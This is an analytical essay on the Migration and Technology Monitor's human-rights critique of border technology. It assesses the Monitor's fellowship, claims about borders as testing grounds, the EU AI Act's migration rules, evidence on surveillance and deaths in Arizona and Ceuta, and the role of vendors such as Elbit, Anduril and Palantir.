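# The Migration and Technology Monitor's human-rights critique of border technology and its place in AI governance

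## What is the Migration and Technology Monitor, and how does it hope to bring about change?

The Migration and Technology Monitor is a small project that studies and criticises the technology states use to control migration. It keeps an online archive of reports and recorded discussions, and has paid three groups of fellows to do their own work. The fellows have lived through migration or displacement, or live under military occupation. The Monitor also keeps a wider circle of researchers, journalists and lawyers in touch. Its central complaint is that governments and companies build border technology without asking "people on the move", its term for migrants, refugees and asylum seekers whatever their legal status.

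### Origins and people

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist who began working with migrants in 2008, runs the Monitor as part of her job at the Refugee Law Lab at York University in Toronto. Florian Schmitz coordinates the fellowship with her.

The project grew out of research Molnar was already doing. She had co-written *Bots at the Gate*, a 2018 report on automated decisions in Canada's immigration system. In October 2019 she joined European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, as Mozilla Fellow. In EDRi's *Mozilla Fellow Petra Molnar joins us to work on AI & discrimination* (2019), she set out her plan: interview affected people, technologists and policymakers, then campaign for rules on AI in migration that put human rights at the centre. (She appears as a 2020 fellow in the Mozilla Foundation's *Petra Molnar*, a profile page. It is the same fellowship.)

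In July 2020, York's Centre for Refugee Studies won a public research grant for the new Refugee Law Lab, which made Molnar its associate director that month. The Mozilla and Ford foundations were funding her border research at the time, according to the lab's news page *Apply for a 2024 Migration + Tech Monitor Fellowship* (2023). On 9 November 2020, the lab and EDRi published *Technological Testing Grounds*, for which Molnar drew on more than 40 conversations with refugees and other people on the move.

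The Monitor launched the next day, at an event with the campaign group Privacy International. In OpenGlobalRights' *Nothing about us without us*, its founders put the start in 2021. But the Monitor's own website gives the exact date of the launch and names the speakers, so 2020 is the more reliable date.

### The tools in question

Border technology is any tool used to watch, identify, sort or make decisions about people who cross borders, whether or not it uses AI. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

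- Biometric databases hold fingerprints, iris prints, facial images and the like, which, as Amnesty International's *The Digital Border* has it in a glossary, serve to identify a person or confirm who they are. Iris scanning in refugee camps is an example.
- Risk scores rank people by the threat they supposedly pose. The Israeli army's Wolf Pack database gives Palestinian civilians in the West Bank a rating of red, yellow or green, and soldiers use it through a phone app, Blue Wolf.
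- Surveillance towers and drones watch from a distance. Towers with cameras stand along the US–Mexico border, and drones patrol the Mediterranean.
- Automated visa decisions hand some or all of the judgement on an application to software. Canada was already using automated decision-making in immigration applications when Molnar joined EDRi.
- Spyware gives an outsider hidden access to a phone. WhatsApp warned 61 European journalists and civil society members that someone had targeted them with Graphite, a product of the Israeli company Paragon Solutions, as told in the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists' phones were infiltrated with spyware*.

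The Monitor uses "border" to mean most places where a state decides who may move or stay. Its subject therefore includes some technology used far from any frontier, such as Wolf Pack, which operates inside occupied territory, and spyware, which works wherever the phone is.

### The theory of change

No single document lays out how the Monitor expects its work to change anything. The reasoning has to come from several texts, and it goes roughly like this:

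1. States and companies try out risky tools at borders, because accountability is weakest there. The Monitor's team states this outright in openDemocracy's *Nothing about us, without us*.
2. People on the move are the first to meet these tools and the last to have a say in them. The team states this too.
3. The tools then spread to everyone else. Also stated: what happens at the margins "becomes the blueprint for the rest".
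4. People on the move should therefore lead the research, with proper pay, and others should treat what they know as expertise. Stated, and the reason for the fellowship.
5. Research done this way is more accurate, and policy that draws on it works better. Molnar (2026), in *Why Global Majority Leadership Matters for Tech and Migration Policy Today*, makes this argument in her own name.
6. Governments that meet this evidence, or the pressure it creates, will change the tools or drop them. This one is an inference. Something like it has to be true if the rest is to end in new law, but the Monitor does not explain how it would happen.

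The Refugee Law Lab comes closest to explaining how the Monitor's work would bring about change. It describes the Monitor's "primary goal" as impact, and speaks of getting the public, the media and policymakers interested. Their interest would be a start, but much more would have to happen before a contract was cancelled or a law amended.

How much the gap matters depends on why border technology does harm. Molnar attributes the harm partly to ignorance, arguing that when governments and firms leave affected people out, they end up with tools that are badly designed or badly used. Testimony could plausibly help in such cases. For example, an official who learns that a database is full of wrong entries has good reason to fix it.

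But the Monitor also thinks that much of the harm is deliberate. *Fellowship for Refugees Redefines the Effects of Surveillance Technologies* (2023), a Migration and Technology Monitor press release, says that countries in many cases install automated surveillance to illegally deny people access to asylum. If so, a report that surveillance is preventing asylum claims gives a government that wants fewer of them no reason to stop. A court, a parliament or voters would have to force the change. The Monitor probably emphasizes the spread of border technology because it gives citizens who will never claim asylum a reason of their own to object.

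The Monitor also seeks change in ways that do not depend on persuading governments. Its fellowship pays for tools that people on the move can use themselves, and its 2025 call for applications suggested several ways AI could help them, such as planning safe routes, monitoring border guards' conduct and making asylum services easier to access through language software. The Monitor therefore objects to who controls migration technology and what it is used for, rather than to the technology itself.

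### The fellowship

The first five fellows started in 2023, each with US$50,000 from a programme supported by the Open Society Foundations. More than 100 people had applied, according to *Launch of Fellowship for Refugees on Border Surveillance* (2023), a session notice from the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. For the 2025 cohort, the Monitor received 510 applications for five places, and what it calls a full-time stipend had fallen to $30,000 for 12 months. That amount will go much further in Uganda or Nepal than in Minnesota, where one of the 2025 fellows lives.

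Molnar defends paying a few fellows well rather than many a little. "Of course, we could have had 30 fellows," she said in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Building Bridges in Times of Divide*, adding that the Monitor pays fellows as colleagues and does not see them as beneficiaries.

The Monitor deliberately makes applying easy. In its 2025 call, it asked for a project plan of up to 1,200 words and a personal statement, which could be a video, and welcomed rough ideas and budgets. It gave priority to people outside Europe and North America, and to women and LGBTQIA+ applicants. Fellows attend a monthly webinar on subjects such as finance, media work and research ethics, and present their project at one or more public events, for which the Monitor offers no extra money.

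Fellows also help choose their successors. Members of the first cohort helped write the scoring criteria for the second, went through the candidates in a seven-hour online meeting, interviewed eight and chose five. The second cohort did the same for the third, cutting the 510 applications to ten finalists and then five projects. Two people share one of those projects, so the third cohort has six members, bringing the Monitor's reported total to 16 fellows.

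People who have lived in a camp are likely to be good judges of what will work in one. The fellows' projects suggest that the community is not just picking people who agree with it, which is a natural worry when a community picks its own successors.

Verónica Martinez, a reporter in Ciudad Juárez, spent the fellowship on CBP One, the phone app through which the Biden administration managed asylum requests at the US–Mexico border. One of her newspaper articles covered how illegal crossings outnumbered the appointments the app gave out. She concluded, in line with the Monitor's own position, that the app's makers had not designed it around the needs of asylum seekers and that it was extending the US border digitally into Mexico.

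Rajendra Paudel, who spent more than eight years as a migrant worker in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, used the fellowship to build a mobile app for Nepalis going abroad to work. He told the Migration and Technology Monitor that, by his own estimate, he could directly help around 1,000 workers and indirectly reach more than three million. The larger figure looks more like a potential audience than a count of people helped.

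In *Fake visas and complex databases*, published by openDemocracy, Paudel described how recruitment agents enter wrong details in Nepal's database of workers abroad. The errors then spread to linked systems such as the Social Security Fund, often without the worker knowing. He proposes training so that workers can insist on correct data. "Technology itself is not the main problem; lack of awareness and accountability is," he wrote. This seems at odds with the manifesto that fellows drafted in 2025, which holds that technological systems are never neutral.

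Nery Santaella, a Venezuelan refugee in Colombia, wants to use chatbots as a source of data, to give aid groups a "near real-time picture" of the difficulties refugees face on their journeys. She would write security protocols first, and would analyse actions rather than personal data. Even so, a critic of border surveillance could fairly ask who else might want the information.

Other projects have less to do with surveillance. Simon Drotti, who lives in the Bidibidi settlement in northern Uganda, developed Memory Scroll, an app in which refugees record their own stories. Nuria Arias and Ever Martinez, the pair in the third cohort, are making a graphic novel about the technology of US immigration detention. For their safety, the Migration and Technology Monitor shows drawings instead of their faces.

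### Nairobi

The fellows met in person for the first time in Nairobi in November 2025. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, co-hosted the gathering with the Monitor and planned for half the participants to be fellows and half to be researchers from the Global North. The choice of city was practical as well as symbolic, because people with Syrian, Sudanese or Palestinian passports would have found it very hard to reach Europe or the United States. Even so, travel restrictions kept some people away at the last minute.

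Participants discussed how biometric registration can expose refugees to harm later, and how enforcement agencies can reuse data that aid workers collected. They also shared methods, including encrypted messaging and community mapping. Molnar likened the event to the 1955 Bandung conference, at which 29 Asian and African states set out a politics independent of the old empires. That is a large comparison for a workshop, but it conveys the significance she wants the meeting to have.

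Even the length of the gathering is uncertain. Molnar wrote in February 2026 that it lasted three days, but she and Schmitz wrote in openDemocracy that it lasted two. The Böll Foundation's announcement does not give the number of days.

The manifesto came out of Nairobi, and a report, *Building a Different World – From the Ground Up!*, followed in February 2026. Molnar, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, co-wrote the report, which presents the manifesto and the fellows' accomplishments, according to the centre's notice, *Building a Different World*.

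### Does the method work?

The evidence for the Monitor's theory of change is stronger for some parts than for others. The Monitor and its fellows have produced an archive, apps and journalism, and five fellows wrote articles for openDemocracy's special issue *The World of Fluid Technology and Moving People*. One of these, *Israeli border tech is not about security*, is Issa Amro's account of living under cameras and drones in Hebron. In 2023 the UN human rights office worked with the Refugee Law Lab and the University of Essex on a report that favoured a human-rights approach to digital borders. The UN partnership belongs to the lab more than to the fellowship, so it is weak evidence for the effect of research led by people on the move.

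Fellows may also be gaining recognition as experts. Wael Qarssifi, a Syrian journalist from the first cohort, and Mona Shtaya, a Palestinian digital rights activist from the second, were listed as speakers for the Internet Governance Forum's *The Walls Have Eyes* (2025). But Molnar and Schmitz were among its organisers. Invitations from people with no tie to the Monitor, ideally those who buy or regulate the technology, would be better evidence.

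Changes in policy are much harder to find. The Monitor's website promotes a call by 192 organisations and individuals for the European Union to protect people on the move in its AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Molnar now cites that law as a policy failure because its protections fall short at the border.

In Malaysia, early and accurate reporting did not stop the government from introducing another refugee registration system. Qarssifi reported for Al Jazeera in August 2022, before the fellowship existed, that refugees feared a new government tracking system was a trap. Refugees later described being pushed to register with promises of legal work, according to Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia New Refugee Registration System Raises Concerns* (2026). The system introduced in 2026 has cards that let refugees stay "while awaiting resettlement", although only 1,970 refugees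 left Malaysia for resettlement in 2025. It would be unfair to expect one journalist to stop a government, and Qarssifi told the Monitor that he keeps going even when he feels his reporting has no direct impact.

The Monitor's founders say openly that they have a cause and expect no quick results. The lab rejects "research for research's sake", and Molnar said in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Distinguished Fellow Petra Molnar* (2026) that research is "never apolitical". This doesn't make the fellows' findings wrong, but it makes an outside assessment more valuable. There seems to be none, as the Monitor and the lab produced the February 2026 report themselves. An evaluator would want to trace at least one contract, court ruling or clause of law back to something a fellow found.

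Funding is also uncertain. The Open Society Foundations supported the first cohort, but the 2025 call did not name a funder. The third cohort's term ran to May 2026. In June, the Migration and Technology Monitor's homepage featured the report, the manifesto and the fellows' articles, but did not mention a fourth cohort.

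## Are borders zones without law where AI is tested on people?

The Monitor's claim that borders are testing grounds for risky technology combines three ideas: the tools are experimental, the law is absent or weak, and the tools later spread to everyone else. Some border tools are clearly experiments. Law does exist at borders, though it is often weakly enforced, and there is little evidence so far that the tools spread inland.

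### Where the claim comes from

In *Technological Testing Grounds*, Molnar (2020) wrote that certain places serve as testing grounds because regulation there is limited and an "anything goes" attitude prevails. Her main example was Greece, where the government had adopted new rules on police drones, which covered watching for migrants in border regions, and Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, was piloting a surveillance balloon at sea. The summary in EDRi's *Booklet* said more bluntly that "very little regulation exists" and that people on the move are becoming "guinea pigs".

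Molnar held about 40 conversations with people on the move in Brussels and Greece in the summer and early autumn of 2020. She also held 35 meetings and interviews with campaigners, officials, companies and academics. In Brussels she met over thirty undocumented people, most of them from Eritrea or Ethiopia, in one occupied building.

Interviews like these are good for learning how people experience a system, and they can turn up harms that no official thought to look for. One man, Kaleb, said he felt like "a piece of meat without a life, just fingerprints and eye scans". But 40 people whom a researcher met through a few communities cannot show how common a harm is, or whether the law is weaker at a border than in, say, a police station or a welfare office. Many of the people in Brussels did not know which technologies they had encountered, so they could hardly say whether a tool was new.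 (Their not knowing is a problem in itself, since nobody can challenge a tool they have never heard of.)

Molnar took the idea further in her 2024 book *The Walls Have Eyes*, where she calls borders legal "black holes". Taken literally, that would mean no law applies there. Her claim in her 2020 report is more careful and much easier to defend. She wrote that states have "clear domestic and international legal obligations" when they use these tools, but that regulation written specifically for migration technology was missing.

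### Are the tools experimental?

iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie detector for travellers, certainly was. The trial cost €4.5 million and ended in 2019, according to The Star's *EU’s lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021). Its aim, as CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* has it on the EU's research database, was to speed up crossings and make checks more secure. The system combined lie detection with biometric checks, document checks and risk assessment.

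Travellers filled in an online form, uploaded their documents and answered questions from an animated border guard. Software analysed their faces as they spoke. It used 38 features, such as blinks of the left eye and increasing redness of the face, to judge whether someone was lying, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024). The system would send anyone it doubted to a human officer for further checks. The pilots took place at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. (Molnar's 2020 report puts them in airports, which seems to be a mistake.)

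An earlier version of the system had a 76 percent success rate in early tests, according to Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers*. That is better than chance but would be useless for screening crowds. In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) argued that the system was very unlikely to work in practice. They used Bayesian analysis, which calculates how far to trust an alarm given how rare lying is among the people screened.

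Suppose 100,000 people cross a border, 100 of them are lying, and the software is right 76 percent of the time about both liars and honest people.

- It flags 76 of the 100 liars.
- It also flags 24 percent of the 99,900 honest travellers, which is 23,976 people.
- Only about one flagged traveller in 316 is therefore lying.

Even if one traveller in ten lied, roughly three-quarters of those flagged would be honest. This estimate also assumes that the software can detect lying. Molnar points out that people from different cultures communicate differently, and that trauma can keep a refugee from recalling events clearly.

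iBorderCtrl was an experiment, and probably a bad one, but it is weaker evidence that states experiment on the people least able to object. A reporter for The Intercept (2019) took the test and found that it was voluntary. The system was for travellers who register before their journey, and most refugees don't arrive that way. Refusing a border official is harder than refusing a survey, but this was still quite different from compulsory testing on asylum seekers.

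The Intercept reported that other EU countries might adopt the system if the pilot succeeded. No border authority is known to have done so.

Finding out what the project had learned was harder than it should have been. The developers presented their method at a conference, in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018). But when Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for the project's documents, the EU's research agency released only one in full and another in part. It withheld many others to protect the companies' commercial interests, according to ARTICLE 19's *EU*.

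Breyer sued in March 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court found that the agency had not properly justified several of its refusals. Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl* recounts that the public could see passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general, but that other information was still withheld to protect commercial interests. Breyer appealed and lost in September 2023.

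In EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, Molnar said that the 2021 ruling "highlights the risky nature" of such trials. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the case was about access to documents and the judges did not decide whether the lie detector was safe or lawful. The case does show that parts of a publicly funded experiment can be kept secret to protect companies' interests.

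Robot dogs are a weaker example. The US Department of Homeland Security announced in 2022 that four-legged robots had joined its border equipment. But according to search and rescue groups in Arizona and Texas cited in *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies* (Molnar, 2026), the machines "do not appear to be widely used", and nobody had seen them crossing the Sonoran desert. Molnar adds that this does not mean they are not there, which is true, but it is not evidence that they are. For now, the announcement is better evidence of publicity than of an experiment on migrants.

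Critics who focus on futuristic tools risk helping vendors promote them. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik want researchers to stop assuming that such systems do what their makers claim, and to ask what other purposes the projects serve. Molnar herself now warns that robot dogs and autonomous submarines can draw attention away from visa-sorting algorithms and biometric registration.

Her own interviews support this. Negasi, an Ethiopian in his twenties, told her that Belgian police handcuffed him and made him give his fingerprints. They matched a record in Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, because he had already claimed asylum in Germany. He spent 30 days in jail before Belgium deported him there. Eurodac was an established system, not an experiment, and it worked as its designers intended.

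### Is the law absent?

Negasi's case also counts against the idea of a legal void, because EU asylum rules provide for exactly this kind of match and transfer. Other laws apply at borders too. Refugee law forbids states to send people back to persecution. The European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protect people whatever their immigration status, and data protection law covers fingerprints and face scans.

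Some of this law works. The Intercept's reporter used European privacy law to get a copy of the lie detector's results, which travellers did not usually see. Molnar's 2020 report mentions a legal challenge that ended the use of a British visa algorithm.

The clearest case comes from Greece, her main example of a testing ground. In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over two systems in refugee camps. Centaur watches the camps with cameras and drones, and Hyperion controls who enters and leaves, partly by fingerprint. The authority found that the ministry had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had not cooperated fully with the investigation. It gave the ministry three months to comply but did not order it to switch the systems off.

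The authority did apply the law to the camps, but only after the ministry had introduced the systems and civil society groups had complained.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, was a chance to set rules before such systems go into use. Its main tool is a list of "high-risk" systems, which it allows subject to duties such as technical documentation, data checks and human oversight. These are the articles that matter most at borders:

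- Article 2 excludes AI that anyone uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research, but not testing in real-world conditions, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. A new iBorderCtrl pilot could not escape the Act merely by calling itself research.
- Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with some exceptions, but not at borders. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions from biometric data, so the ban might have caught some lie detectors had it extended to border guards.
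- Article 6 and Annex III put four migration uses on the high-risk list: lie detectors and similar tools, assessments of the risk a person poses, help with deciding asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people. Towers and drones that alert patrols to people are on it, and so is software that tracks individuals in camps, according to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*. Forecasts of migration flows are not, as long as nobody can identify individuals from the data.
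- Article 49 makes providers and public authorities register high-risk systems in an EU database. For migration, the entries go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, as the European Commission's *Article 49* confirms.
- Articles 111 and 113 set the dates, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July 2026.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current dates for the EU's large databases.

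| Border AI | Must comply by |
|---|---|
| New systems on the migration high-risk list | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' systems already in use before then | 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant design change |
| AI in the EU's large migration and policing databases, if in place before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

In December 2026, therefore, the Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind any border agency. An agency that starts using a risk-scoring tool in the summer of 2027 could run it for about three years before the duties apply, provided it makes no major changes to the tool's design.

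Critics are right to see large gaps, though they sometimes overstate them. The Act's bans already apply to the EU's databases, and AI components introduced after the August 2027 cut-off get no extension. Jones and Lanneau (2025) therefore go too far in *Automating Authority*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, when they call the treatment of these databases "a total exemption from the law until 2030".

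Fathallah (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*, notes that the Act restricts remote biometric identification in "publicly accessible spaces" but does not count border zones among them, and concludes that this permits "unregulated use" of AI to capture migrants' data. The exclusion does remove one protection, but the Commission classes live facial recognition at crossing points as high-risk, and data protection law already applies there.

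Secrecy looks like the more serious gap. The Greek regulator acted after outside groups found out about the systems and complained. Article 49 keeps such groups from looking up future systems like Centaur in the EU database. Fathallah points out that the same secrecy covers real-world tests. This part of the Act, if any, supports the picture of a hidden laboratory.

The Protect Not Surveil coalition, an alliance of digital rights and migrants' rights groups, had wanted the EU to go much further and ban lie detectors and individual risk profiling in migration, as well as forecasts that help authorities stop people from reaching Europe. It also opposed special treatment for the EU's databases. The final law permits lie detectors and risk profiling as high-risk systems, leaves aggregate forecasts off the high-risk list and gives the databases extra years to comply. It does grant one of the coalition's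 requests by listing border surveillance as high-risk.

Border agencies could fairly object that borders are heavily regulated. Officials there work under asylum law, visa codes, data protection law and now the AI Act. Borders are distinctive because the law gives officials wide discretion, and because people harmed by their decisions often have no lawyer, little time and no right to stay while they complain.

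Many critics would answer that this is what they mean, since rights that nobody enforces may do little to protect someone in a camp. Molnar's 2020 report supports them, describing immigration decisions as highly discretionary, with weak procedural safeguards.

That is a good reply, but accepting it means dropping the "black hole" claim, which changes the remedy. If there were no law, the remedy would be to write some. If the law exists but nobody enforces it, regulators need money and powers, and outsiders need to know which systems are in use. Where the law itself authorises the harm, as in Negasi's transfer to Germany, better enforcement would lead to more harm.

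### Do the tools spread inland?

Robot dogs are a useful test of the Monitor's "blueprint" argument because Molnar gives dates for both border and city use. Police in Honolulu used one during the COVID-19 pandemic to take homeless people's temperatures. Homeland Security announced its robot dogs for the border in 2022. The New York Police Department announced in May 2023 that it was "re-introducing" robot dogs, so it had used them before. Honolulu's robot seems to have come first, and these dates give no reason to think that New York got the idea from the border.

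Another of Molnar's examples runs in the opposite direction: the US company Securus Technologies collected voiceprints from prisoners, by her account under coercion, before it moved into immigration detention. In a third example, Anduril, which supplies surveillance towers for the US–Mexico border, now builds autonomous submarines for the Australian navy. This shows a company moving from one government customer to another, but it does not show border towers being used in towns.

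It seems more likely that armies, prisons, police forces and border agencies buy from many of the same companies, and that tools pass between them in every direction. The first people targeted may well be those with little power, wherever they are. In Honolulu, for example, police tried the robot on homeless people. The programme ended early after a public outcry, which people crossing the Sonoran desert would find much harder to raise.

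Tools may still have spread from the border in other cases. To show this, someone would need to trace a tool, with dates, from a border contract to a later purchase by a city or welfare office, and show that the border trial influenced that purchase.

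## Who does the Monitor hold responsible for harm, and how do they answer?

The most serious charge against border technology is that it kills people. Molnar (2026), in *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders*, describes Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan woman buried near Greece's border with Turkey. Molnar argues that cameras, drones and sensors push people like Mohammadi into dangerous terrain, and that governments then classify the deaths as accidents caused by geography. The article gives no evidence about the route Mohammadi took or what she was avoiding, so her death only illustrates the claim. The best evidence comes from Arizona, and neither Molnar nor the Monitor produced it.

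### The funnel effect in Arizona

The "funnel effect" is the shift of crossings to more dangerous routes when a state watches or closes the easier ones. The idea is older than most of the technology and was already in the title of a 2006 report by Rubio-Goldsmith, McCormick and colleagues, *The "Funnel Effect" & Recovered Bodies of Unauthorized Migrants*. In 1994 the US government began a strategy called Prevention Through Deterrence, which concentrated agents and barriers in border towns so that people would have to try the desert.

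Surveillance may have created a further funnel within the desert. In *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021) modelled how much energy a person would use to walk across one busy corridor in Arizona, then compared the results with changes in border infrastructure and the places where people had died. They found significant correlations between the locations of surveillance equipment, migrants' routes and human remains. An earlier study of the Altar Valley, *Bodily Inertia and the Weaponization of the Sonoran Desert* (Boyce, Chambers and Launius, 2019), found that migrants were crossing rougher ground over time.

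US officials often blame the heat for the deaths. Chambers, Boyce and Martínez (2022), in *Climate impact or policy choice?*, tested this by checking whether bodies were turning up in places where it is harder to stay cool. They found that the deaths had instead moved towards higher, shadier ground.

In the group's next study, *The contribution of physical exertion to heat-related illness and death*, Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2023) offered a reason. They used records of 2,744 people who died in southern Arizona between 1990 and 2022, either from heat exposure or from an undetermined cause, to estimate how much the walk from the border would have raised each person's body temperature. They took the heat a body makes, subtracted the energy that goes into physical work, adjusted for heat exchanged with the surroundings, and subtracted heat lost through breathing and sweating. Exertion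 explained more of the estimated rise than air temperature did.

This is useful but indirect evidence about terrain. Exertion and air temperature are both inputs to the formula for estimating body temperature, so the regression shows which of them matters more in the model, at places where people died. Nobody measured the walkers' temperatures or recorded their routes, and the study has no comparison group of survivors.

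Heat also helps explain the deaths. A rival team modelled water loss on the summer walk from Nogales to Three Points, Arizona, and found that it matched the pattern of deaths, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported. Ryan Long, the study's senior author, said that many people cross remote desert because the official entry points are heavily fortified. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since enforcement can put people in the desert, where heat and exertion can kill them.

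For every 100,000 Border Patrol arrests in southern Arizona, there were 43 known deaths in 2002 and 316 in 2020. Chambers and colleagues compare deaths with arrests because nobody knows how many people cross. This rate can mislead because it can rise even if the journey is no more dangerous. If 100 people die each year and arrests fall from 100,000 to 50,000 because more people evade the patrols, the rate doubles from 100 to 200.

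Molnar writes that deaths "rose sharply" after the towers arrived. According to Chambers and colleagues, the death rate rose, but the yearly number of deaths "remained consistently high".

It is also hard to separate the towers' effect on deaths from that of the government's other border measures. Between 2006 and 2013 it added towers, checkpoints and criminal prosecutions. It was also building walls, and *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* reports a substantial increase in deaths after the Secure Fence Act, the law behind many of those walls. A study comparing similar valleys that got towers at different times would help isolate the towers' effect.

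Undiscovered bodies would tend to hide a funnel effect rather than create one, because hikers, ranchers and police mostly go to lower ground near roads and are more likely to miss deaths in remote places. The Arizona Daily Star did its own mapping and found that deaths were occurring ever further from towns and closer to the border, with nearly half in mountains. The shift toward the border fits rougher terrain better than it fits longer walks.

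There is strong evidence that enforcement has moved people into deadlier terrain, and decent evidence that surveillance has added to this, though much of the latter comes from one group of researchers. No one knows how many deaths the towers themselves have caused.

US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, says its towers also help agents find people in distress. This is plausible, since agents can send help as well as make an arrest when a camera detects someone on foot. The Arizona Daily Star found that the Border Patrol, local police and volunteers work hard at rescues, but nobody is in charge across some 20 jurisdictions.

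A count of rescues would not show whether a tower saves lives overall, because it could help rescuers save everyone it detects and still cause deaths among people who walk around it. The agency's count of deaths is also incomplete, because its rules exclude people whom local rescuers find dead and those who die in hospital after a rescue (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025).

### What happened at Ceuta

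Molnar's most recent example is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of North Africa. In late July 2026, she writes, tens of thousands of people swam around its breakwaters and at least 88 died in waters full of cameras, sensors and patrol boats. Spanish officials had given the same death toll, according to Euronews' *At least 88 dead in Ceuta migrant rush, Spanish officials say* (2026). Counts varied in the following weeks. By 21 August the toll was more than 90, and over 72,000 people had crossed, according to ABC News' *Burials begin for migrants who died attempting to cross* (2026).

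Molnar's explanation is weaker. The rush began with false rumours on social media that the border was open (Oubachir, 2026, *Runaway online rumors sparked frantic rush by migrants to the Spanish enclave*, Associated Press). Some people drowned, and others died in a crush at a narrow concrete breakwater, where swimmers climbed over one another to get ashore. Molnar mentions neither the rumours nor the crush in her article.

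The theory about Arizona is that people spread out into remote country to avoid being seen, but at Ceuta people converged on the best-known crossing point because they thought nobody would stop them. Surveillance did affect some people's plans. Facebook users shared screenshots from ship-tracking sites to point out when there seemed to be few coast guard patrols, but this is far from enough to show that cameras caused the deaths.

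Ceuta better supports an argument about the border as a whole. People who have no legal way to travel and face a fortified land border will try the sea, and a rumour can send them all at once. The equipment also failed to prevent a disaster that happened in full view. Ceuta's officials say they warned Madrid of a surge in arrivals, while the Spanish Interior Ministry says it received no warning of a mass arrival. In either case, it is not obvious that more cameras would have helped.

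### Deaths "by design"

Molnar uses Ceuta and Arizona to support the argument of her open-access 2026 book, *Border Necrotechnics*. She uses the term "border necrotechnics" for the automated systems, databases and surveillance through which, she argues, states and companies decide whose lives are "killable, deportable, or indefinitely surveilled". The idea builds on the philosopher Achille Mbembe's "necropolitics", a sovereign's power to expose some populations to death.

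Part of Molnar's argument is that border technology obscures who is responsible for deaths. A soldier who shoots someone at a fence is visibly responsible, but when a database flags a traveller, a sensor closes off a path and a contractor maintains the sensor, no one person seems to have killed anybody. Molnar wants the state and its suppliers to answer for the combined result. She also argues that the system is fundamentally racial, because it descends from colonial controls on movement and still mostly restricts people from outside the West. She therefore sees the deaths as the system "working as designed".

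"Designed" could mean at least three things here:

- **Intended:** officials want people to die.
- **Foreseen:** officials expect deaths and go ahead for other reasons.
- **Tolerated:** officials see the deaths happening and keep the policy.

There is very good evidence that US officials foresaw deaths. The Border Patrol's 1994 plan, which Chambers and colleagues quote, warned that people crossing remote areas could find themselves "in mortal danger". In 1997 government auditors wrote that if the strategy succeeded, "deaths may increase". The government expanded the strategy over the next two decades as people kept dying, so it is also hard to deny that officials tolerated the deaths.

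The documents do not show that anyone wanted people to die, and Chambers and colleagues say that this was never precisely the government's aim. But deterrence through terrain works only if the terrain is frightening, so the planners did intend the hardship and some of the danger that came with it. People who deliberately make a journey dangerous cannot claim to be surprised by the resulting deaths, and that is a serious charge even if they did not wish to kill anyone.

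An American plan from 1994 isn't evidence of what Greek or Spanish officials expected. Molnar would need similar documents from them to make the same case about Evros or Ceuta.

### The companies

Molnar also criticizes the border industry, the firms that sell to border and immigration authorities. She and other critics say that these firms promote the view that migration is a security problem their products can solve, use trade secrecy to hide error rates, and resell tools from war zones. These criticisms apply more to some companies than to others.

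Molnar's own example is Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company she accuses of marketing technology "battle-tested in Palestine" for use in Arizona. In 2014 Customs and Border Protection gave Elbit's American subsidiary a $145 million contract for surveillance towers in southern Arizona, and Elbit has openly promoted its experience on Israel's borders. The company sees that experience as evidence that the product works, while Molnar sees it as profiting from testing on people under occupation, and both can be true. But Elbit won the contract long after Arizona's death rate had started to climb, so its towers cannot have started the rise.

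Anduril, an American firm founded in 2017, makes towers that need less human attention. Radar picks up movement, a camera turns towards it, and software classifies it as a person, an animal or a vehicle before alerting an agent. Customs and Border Protection made the towers a permanent programme in 2020 and planned to have 200. The company defends its work largely on political grounds, arguing that elected governments should decide border policy and that technology firms should be willing to equip them.

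That defence is weaker when the rules for spending favour the supplier. In July 2025 Congress set aside about $6.2 billion for border technology and barred the agency from spending it on towers that had not passed tests of their ability to work autonomously. This condition suited Anduril very well. It doesn't prove that Anduril wrote the rule, but critics worry about this kind of link between product and policy.

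Palantir, a data analysis company, works mostly on enforcement inside the United States. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay it about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software to help the agency choose whom to arrest, track departures and manage deportation cases. Palantir replies that its customers own the data and make the decisions, and that its software controls who can see what and records their searches. Those controls and records are useful protections against a rogue employee, but they do much less for people the agency is using the software to find, since finding them is the purpose of the contract.

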